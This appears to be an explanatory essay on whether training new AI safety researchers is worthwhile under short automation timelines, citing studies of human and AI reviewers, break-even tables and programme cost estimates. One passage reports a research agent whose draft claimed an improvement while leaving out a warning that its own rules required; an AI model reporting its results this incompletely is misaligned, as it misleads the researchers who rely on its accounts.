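| Training | Checks the person could probably do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One year | Whether the code does what the paper claims and the reported numbers are right | Reads the model's replies and finds that the code counted nonsense as a dangerous answer |
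| Three years | Whether the experiment answers the question | Notices that any further training, and not just the kind under test, could have caused the effect |
| Six years | Whether the measure captures what matters, and how much the evidence proves together | Realises that ten reassuring papers all depend on the same doubtful assumption |

The one-year checks are the easiest to learn, but AI is already good at many of them.

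### How well do people catch errors?

Human reviewers miss most errors even in research written by people. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports that reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had planted in manuscripts. Training in how to review papers helped little, although such training is very different from spending years doing research.

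People did much worse in a small trial of AI-written research. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) planted 36 errors in a paper and gave eight participants an hour to find them. The study was designed for machine-learning researchers. Four participants had the paper and the code but could not use AI, and together they found one planted error. The other four also had a complete record of the research and an AI agent that could search it, and they found an average of 3.5 errors each.

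That is 14 times as many per person, but still only about a tenth of the errors. The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the record and how much from the agent. It was also too small to show whether experience helps, and Queen and colleagues were testing their own system.

Queen and colleagues altered 25 of 50 claims from a research report and asked an AI auditor to find them. On a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms, the auditor scored 0.965 out of 1 with the full research record and 0.268 with only the report. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) similarly found that an automated auditor did little better than chance at spotting four kinds of flaw from a paper alone, but much better with the logs and code. A skilled person outside an AI company may therefore be unable to check the company's research properly unless it shares those records.

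AI reviewers can also find many errors from the paper alone, though how many depends on the kind of error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The two best systems in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found 77% and 81% of the errors planted in machine-learning papers. The best systems found a much larger share of errors than human reviewers did in the older trials, and the worst system in Litvak's test found about the same share as the humans, but the older trials used different papers and errors.

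All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions. To notice a missing control experiment or warning, a reviewer has to know what should have been there, which usually takes experience. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which somebody has to check. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. AI reviewers raised significant points more often than even the best human reviewer of each paper, but they also made more wrong or unclear points. Newer models may make fewer of these.

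*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of 72 data-analysis projects. The AI found faulty code and invalid methods that people often overlooked, but it was worse than people at interpreting statistics, suggesting improvements and applying knowledge of the subject. The AI and human reviewers mostly found different problems, so using both was better than using either alone.

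Research agents have a similar weakness. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents wrote five papers whose numbers a reviewer could reproduce exactly, but the main faults were in the interpretation. One agent planned control runs on scrambled data, which produced changes as large as the real data did. Its draft still reported the improvement without the warning that its own rules required. Rerunning the code would not have revealed this mistake, but a researcher with three years of training should recognise it.

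Even six years of experience doesn't guarantee reliable judgement. A computational biologist directed one of Queen and colleagues' projects, in which the agent treated genes as related because their names began with the same letters. The error came to light only in a later audit. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

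People may contribute more by deciding what to pursue than by catching errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) covers three experiments in which one person worked with several agents. The person caught 9–20% of the errors, while the lead agent caught 41–48%. But the person made the first decision on 40–47% of the ideas, about twice the share they proposed.

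It is hard to say how much such decisions improve the research. In another of Queen and colleagues' tests, agents built models to predict how mutations affect proteins. The median correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements was 0.551 when a machine-learning scientist chose the hypotheses and 0.531 when the agents worked alone. However, the version with the scientist also used a stronger AI model for much of the work. Human direction might matter more in research that has no such score.

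These results don't show how much better a person with six years of training is than a person with one. They suggest that someone who can only check code will soon have little to add, while someone who can interpret results and notice what is missing will stay useful for longer. An economics PhD student who specialised in insurance directed another of Queen and colleagues' projects, so people may be able to interpret results and notice gaps in their own speciality before they finish a PhD.

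### Reasons to expect little demand for late-trained people

**People may not check AIs' results for long.** *Automation collapse*, a forum post on automated safety research, mentions a stage at which people trust AIs to know when they are right and stop checking their results. The post sets this stage aside because reaching it would require more capable AI than most automation plans start with. But AI research could speed up so much that the stage comes soon after substantial automation. Companies may also stop checking before they have good reason to, because checking slows them down.

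**A few people may be enough to check the important results.** Suppose a company's decision to release a model depends on 100 results, and a senior researcher needs a week to check each one. Two people could do this in about a year. If the company wants an answer within a month, it needs about 25, which is still a small share of the field.

Demand for trained researchers would be higher if AI produced far more important results, or if AI reviewers couldn't replace human ones. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a panel of nine AI judges who made the same mistakes so often that they were worth only about two independent votes. If every pair of judges has equally correlated errors, the standard formula implies that a thousand judges would be worth about 2.3 votes. A person who makes different mistakes could therefore add more than hundreds of extra AI judges. But people share biases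 too, so the hundredth human reviewer would add much less than the first.

**Employers can choose people who are already senior.** By October 2029, someone who starts training now will have three years of experience, and someone who started in 2023 will have six. Employers expect to need more people who set research agendas and fewer who carry them out.

**More training may not solve the problem.** *Automated alignment is harder than you think* discusses choosing human judges carefully and training them better, but predicts that this won't be enough because human judgement has limits. Six years of training won't help someone judge an AI's argument if it depends on concepts that nobody can follow.

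**AI may automate research before other safety work.** Empirical alignment research uses many of the same skills as the research that makes AI more capable, which companies have strong reasons to automate. Negotiating a law or persuading a regulator depends on personal trust and legal authority, so a recruit might stay useful longer in governance. Other technical work could be automated before conceptual alignment research. Carlsmith expects forecasting, cybersecurity and hardware for monitoring computing power to be easier to evaluate, which would make them easier to automate.

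### How much value would have to remain?

A recruit who finishes training after substantial automation has to make up for the research their mentor gave up to train them and for whatever else the recruit could have done. Let a year of an ordinary trained researcher's work before automation be worth 1. If a mentor who spends an hour a week with a recruit loses a tenth of that each year, three years of mentoring reduce the mentor's research by 0.3.

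The table shows how much each year of the recruit's work after automation must be worth for the training to break even. The alternative is other useful work that the recruit could start immediately and continue until human checking ends. The recruit does no useful research during the three years of training.

| Years of human checking left after training | To repay the mentoring | To match an alternative worth 0.1 a year | To match an alternative worth 0.5 a year |
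|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.30 | 4.10 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.86 |

With two years of checking left, a new researcher's work must be worth 15% of a researcher's pre-automation output to make up for the mentoring. It must be worth 140% to match an alternative worth half a researcher's output. That is possible if judgement becomes scarce, since an hour of good judgement became two to four times as valuable in the example where execution work was free.

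The recruit must also get a job where their judgement matters. If only one in five does and the others switch to the alternative after training, the three break-even values for two years of checking rise to 0.75, 1.6 and 5.

Someone who can tell whether an experiment answers its question might reach 0.4, and an excellent research lead might exceed 1. Someone who can only rerun code and compare numbers probably wouldn't justify the mentoring, because an agent can do the same work for a few dollars. Training someone late is therefore worthwhile mainly if they develop good judgement during training, find a job that uses it, and have at least a year or two before hand-off.

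## Which training routes are worth starting under which timelines?

A six-month fellowship is worth starting under almost any timelines for someone who already has machine-learning skills and can get a place. Five years of training is a poor bet for someone who expects substantial automation in about two years, unless they can do useful research long before they finish or will become a much better researcher than people who train for less time.

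The table applies the simple model of a recruit's value to three routes. It shows the share of expected value that a recruit keeps despite the delay, first with the usual training time and then with training time cut by a third. The one-third cut is a generous assumption about how much time AI help might save, because the trials suggest a saving of about a fifth on the basics and don't measure savings on research judgement.

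| Route | Training lag | Median of 2 years | Median of 5 years | Median of 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship for someone with machine-learning skills | 6 months | 84% | 93% | 98% |
| The same with AI help | 4 months | 89% | 95% | 98% |
| Retraining from a related field | 2 years | 50% | 76% | 91% |
| The same with AI help | 16 months | 63% | 83% | 94% |
| Student starting from the beginning | 5 years | 18% | 50% | 79% |
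| The same with AI help | 3 years 4 months | 31% | 63% | 86% |

Shortening the lag makes the biggest proportional difference to long routes under short timelines. With a two-year median, AI help increases the student's share by more than three-quarters, but the fellow's by only about 6%. The student still keeps a smaller share than someone who retrains for two years without AI help, whichever median applies.

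Six months is optimistic even for a fellow, because it leaves almost no time for applications. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* tells readers to expect learning and job hunting to take about a year. But a careers adviser who has spoken with hundreds of people about working on AI risks thinks efficient, driven people from many backgrounds can switch within three months.

Hiring can take longer than the training. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, an article based on interviews, describes a senior professional who spent eight months in an eight-stage hiring process for a job managing a small team. If the median time to automation is two years, the same wait after a six-month fellowship would reduce a fellow's share from 84% to 67%. Shortening the fellowship by a third would raise it only to 71%.

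### When a longer route comes out ahead

The shares compare each recruit with what the same person could have done without the delay, so they don't show which recruit will do the best research. To match someone who retrains for two years, someone who studies for five would have to end up 2.8 times as productive if the median time to automation is two years, 1.5 times if it is five years and 1.15 times if it is fifteen.

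Useful work during training lowers that bar. In the next table, 100% is the expected output of an ordinary trained researcher who starts today. The five-year student produces either nothing until the end of training, or nothing for the first two years and half as much as a trained researcher for the last three. In the third row, the student also ends up 1.5 times as productive as an ordinary researcher.

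| Route | Median of 2 years | Median of 5 years | Median of 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years, no output during training | 18% | 50% | 79% |
| Five years, half output from the third year | 34% | 63% | 85% |
| The same, then 1.5 times the usual output | 43% | 88% | 125% |
| Two years, no output during training | 50% | 76% | 91% |

Doing research at half output from the third year of the five-year route helps the student about as much as making the training a third shorter. Since the five-year route also leads to better final skill, it beats the two-year route if the median time until AI automates the research is five or fifteen years, but not if it is two.

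The ranking can also change if AI takes over some jobs much later than others. Suppose the median time until AI takes over is two years for execution work and fifteen years for a research lead's work. Someone who trains for six months to do execution work can expect to do it for about 2.4 years before AI takes over. A future lead who trains for five years can expect about 14 years of research in a 40-year career. However, the person on the short route can keep learning and may become a lead after a few years on the job. Much of the lead's expected 14 years also comes from scenarios where automation arrives late and one more researcher may matter less.

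Students can start a long training route without committing to finish it. *College life with short AGI timelines* calls school "a great waiting room", because students can build skills and keep applying for jobs without leaving a gap in their CV. It recommends taking a full-time role or a place on a programme such as MATS or Astra when one comes up, but expresses hesitation about leaving college just to study alone and look for work.

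*How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI development* was written by an undergraduate who will graduate in 2028, thinks they could have a PhD in 2031 at the earliest, and is considering dropping out. A PhD usually takes four to six years, so 2032 to 2034 is more realistic. Waiting until then to do any safety research would be a bad plan for someone with short timelines. But the student could apply for fellowships every year until then, and would lose little by staying enrolled.

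### How the Center for AI Safety valued later research

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built more detailed models to compare programmes for students with programmes for professionals. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year's work, done now, by an average machine-learning research scientist at their peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them).

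For each participant, the model multiplies together:

- the hours they spend on research
- the value of their role, with a professor worth ten scientists and an engineer or PhD student worth a tenth of one
- their ability
- the relevance of their topic
- their productivity at that age
- the chance that they still work in AI
- a discount for research that comes later

It sums the result over up to 60 years, subtracts what the participant would have done without the programme, and divides the difference by the cost.

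Under the discount, each year's research is worth 20% less than the previous year's. The reasoning is that new research topics often grow exponentially, so someone who joins when there are three researchers has far more influence than someone who joins when there are 300. The Center thought even 30% was plausible, and that shorter timelines would raise the rate. It also acknowledged the opposite view, that safety work will become more valuable because the best of it needs more advanced models.

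In a simple example, ten undergraduates take part in a programme that costs $200,000. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work from two years after the programme until 60 years after it. Without a discount, each scientist does 58 years of research, so the programme produces an expected total of 11.6 years. With the 20% discount, each scientist's 58 years are worth 2.9, and the expected total is less than 0.6.

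In the full model, the discount, changes in productivity and the chance of leaving AI together reduced the value of student programmes by a factor of about 20 to 70. Among these, the reduction was largest for the Atlas Fellowship, which took school pupils, and smallest for a university group that included PhD students. For professional programmes, the factor was about 14.

These were the final estimates, in quality-adjusted research years per million dollars:

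| Programme | Mainly for | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | School pupils | 4.7 |
| Summer course in machine-learning safety | Undergraduates | 19 |
| University group | Undergraduates and PhD students | 140 |
| Research stipends | Undergraduates | 340 |
| Prize competition | Professionals and PhD students | 390 |
| Conference workshop | Professionals and PhD students | 3,300 |
| Conference social event | Professionals and PhD students | 29,000 |

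The very high figure for the social event depends on an untested assumption that the event slightly changed what attendees would study for years afterwards. The event cost $5,200, or about $15 a person. The Center called most of its inputs first-pass guesses. Switching between two plausible views about which topics matter could change a programme's estimated impact a thousandfold, far more than any difference in training lag. One commenter asked which inputs came from the Center's own opinions and which from evidence such as feedback surveys.

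The comparison between age groups is more useful than the individual estimates, but it needs updating because the models have no separate term for the chance that AI takes over the research. In the simple model of a recruit's value, a constant yearly chance of automation has the same effect as a higher discount rate. If the median time to automation is five years, the total discount rate rises from 20% to about 30% a year. If the median is two years, it rises to 43%.

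The next table shows how many years of present research a whole career of full-time research would be worth. It does not account for changes in productivity or the chance of leaving the field.

| Discount applied | Starts research now | Starts in 2 years | Starts in 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year only | 4.5 | 2.9 | 0.75 |
| Also a 15-year median to automation | 3.7 | 2.2 | 0.43 |
| Also a 5-year median | 2.8 | 1.3 | 0.15 |
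| Also a 2-year median | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.02 |

The Center expected a student entering the third year of college to need roughly eight years to finish a PhD. Under the Center's discount alone, one researcher who starts now is worth about six who start in eight years. Accounting for automation as well raises that number to 18 if the median time to automation is five years, and to 95 if it is two years.

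Undergraduate research stipends and the prize competition were rated almost equally in 2023. With a median timeline of five years or less, the competition would rate much higher, because more of its benefit comes soon. Among the student programmes, the university group rated highest at very high discount rates, because its PhD students would start producing research soonest.

Someone who thinks later research is worth more could still favour students. If research becomes 20% more valuable each year, the expected value of a year's research rises by about 4% a year when the median time to automation is five years, but falls by 15% a year when the median is two.

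### How student groups have responded

Organisers have to decide earlier than researchers do. *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?* warned that the critical period for recruiting might already have begun, while the one for research was still ahead. Recruiting established researchers would shorten the delay before recruits contribute to research, but they have less time to engage and tend to be less open to new ideas. Another forum user thought that, if timelines are short, the critical period for recruiting is already over.

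Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative, a student group, has moved away from teaching beginners, partly because of timelines. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, which covers 2024–25, the group says it will spend less time training new undergraduates, who will soon get the same skills elsewhere. Instead, it wants to form strong teams to work on real problems, with faculty as mentors and experienced student organisers managing the research.

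An organiser at the University of Chicago disagreed. Their group gives very junior students a first research project, which they think helps students get a job at a safety organisation about a year sooner. They estimate that these students still need at least three years in total. They defended the work by arguing that university groups can achieve much more if timelines are longer than five years. They also admitted that they consider short timelines much less likely than most organisers do, and suspected that this influenced their argument.

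The simple model supports the organiser's point about longer timelines. Suppose a first project shortens the lag from four years to three. The student gains a year of research only if AI hasn't taken over the work by then. The expected gain is 0.30 years if the median time to takeover is two years, 0.62 if it is five and 0.85 if it is fifteen. Under short timelines, the saved year adds less research, although it improves the student's prospects proportionally more.

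The Georgia Tech organisers doubted that a first project made much difference. More than 95% of the new undergraduates who wanted to do research with them already had some exposure to technical research. The organisers thought it was more valuable to help students publish their first work on AI safety.

Some groups also steer newcomers towards governance because people can contribute sooner there. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* argues that newcomers can catch up with the latest work in governance even faster than in technical safety, because there is less to study. It recommends answering government requests for comment on AI policy, which also shows students whether policy work suits them. About twelve members of Georgia Tech's group wrote responses on the American government's AI plans in roughly three weeks. That is much faster than any of the research routes,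 though the responses may not influence policy.

### Are generalist jobs a better choice?

Staff at Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run AI safety programmes, argue that the field most needs generalists, such as programme managers, recruiters, chiefs of staff and founders. They say motivated junior people can learn these roles relatively quickly, so training them is valuable even if under three years remain.

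They say research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while non-research vacancies often attract hundreds of applicants but no more than five who meet the core requirements. They count more than 20 fellowships for research but only about seven for non-research work. They also think AI may automate safety research sooner than most other jobs.

Their evidence comes from two years of running training programmes, their experience of hiring and conversations with about 30 senior people. They made the case in spring 2026 while advertising a new three-month residency for generalists, so they had an interest in the conclusion. Their plans suggest that the lag can be much longer than the programme. They hope to place most residents who want a job within twelve months after the residency ends. A resident who needed the full twelve months would have a 15-month lag and keep 65% of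 their expected value with a median timeline of two years, or 84% with a median of five.

The difficulty of getting hired is another reason for caution. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven leaders and talent specialists in it. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects job, and interviewees described employers that would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. Learning the work in three months won't help someone much if employers then take a year to trust them.

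One employer's experience supports the claim about juniors, though it is only a single anecdote. The employer found that some candidates with impressive records in operations did surprisingly badly when they tried the work. Another candidate, who seemed a poorer match on background, did very well because they set priorities, worked thoroughly and used their own judgement. A capable junior might do the same.

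The main advantage of generalist jobs may be that they last longer. If the median time until AI takes over is five years for generalist work and two years for execution work, a person who trains for six months can expect 6.7 years as a generalist or 2.4 as a supervised contributor. Nobody knows whether the gap is that large. Persuading a funder or settling a dispute in a team seems hard to automate, but language models already do the first review of applications at MATS.

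The Center for AI Safety's models can't show which path is better because they count only research. They credit someone who runs a fellowship with the research it produces, but give no credit for persuading a government to regulate AI.

### When should people stop training?

In 2025 a LessWrong user asked what signs should make a potential researcher give up on technical work and look for another way to help. They assumed that an AI could be built to do alignment research safely, and so fast that human efforts become obsolete. If that system arrived tomorrow, there would be little point in training another group of MATS fellows. Some people might get jobs managing AI researchers, but the user expected very few of these and thought beginners probably shouldn't have them.

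The user suggested watching for systems that can do particular parts of the work:

- **AI that invents and tests new control protocols.** Training people to do the same might then be needless, although people could still be useful alongside the AI for anything from weeks to years.
- **AI that designs benchmarks**, once people expect it within twelve months.
- **AI that makes human alignment research obsolete**, again once people expect it within twelve months.

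Something close to the first sign has already appeared, since the agents that Chen and colleagues studied invented and tested their own training methods. But people built the benchmarks, so the study is not evidence that AI can design good benchmarks.

Another AI safety researcher, answering a similar question, thought it would be "pretty obvious" once people no longer had a comparative advantage over AI in safety work. That may be true, but trainees need to know before then. With a year's warning, someone with six months of training left would get only six months of useful work, and someone with three years left would not finish in time.

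Whether someone should stop training depends on how much is left, not on how much they have already done. With a median of two years until AI automates the research, a student starting a five-year route keeps 18% of the value they could expect if they had already finished, while a student with one year left keeps 71%. A student near the end may therefore have little reason to leave, even if the same forecast would be a good reason not to start.

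People on different routes should watch for different signs. Someone preparing for execution work should reconsider when agents can get a reliable result on a mentor's question with no more help than a fellow needs, especially if mentors start offering fewer places. Someone training to lead research has more time. For them, a better sign would be agents choosing questions that experienced researchers agree are worth asking and writing papers that those researchers trust. The agents that tried to write NeurIPS papers did neither of these things.

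Some people may also have reason to keep training even if most forecasts suggest they will finish too late. A forum post about students points out that people may succeed in slowing down AI development. The field would then have more time and would benefit from having many young people who already understood the problem. The post gives no probability for a slowdown. If it is 10%, then for training to be worthwhile, a student who needs a slowdown to finish in time must achieve at least ten times as much after one as they could achieve for certain by doing something else now.
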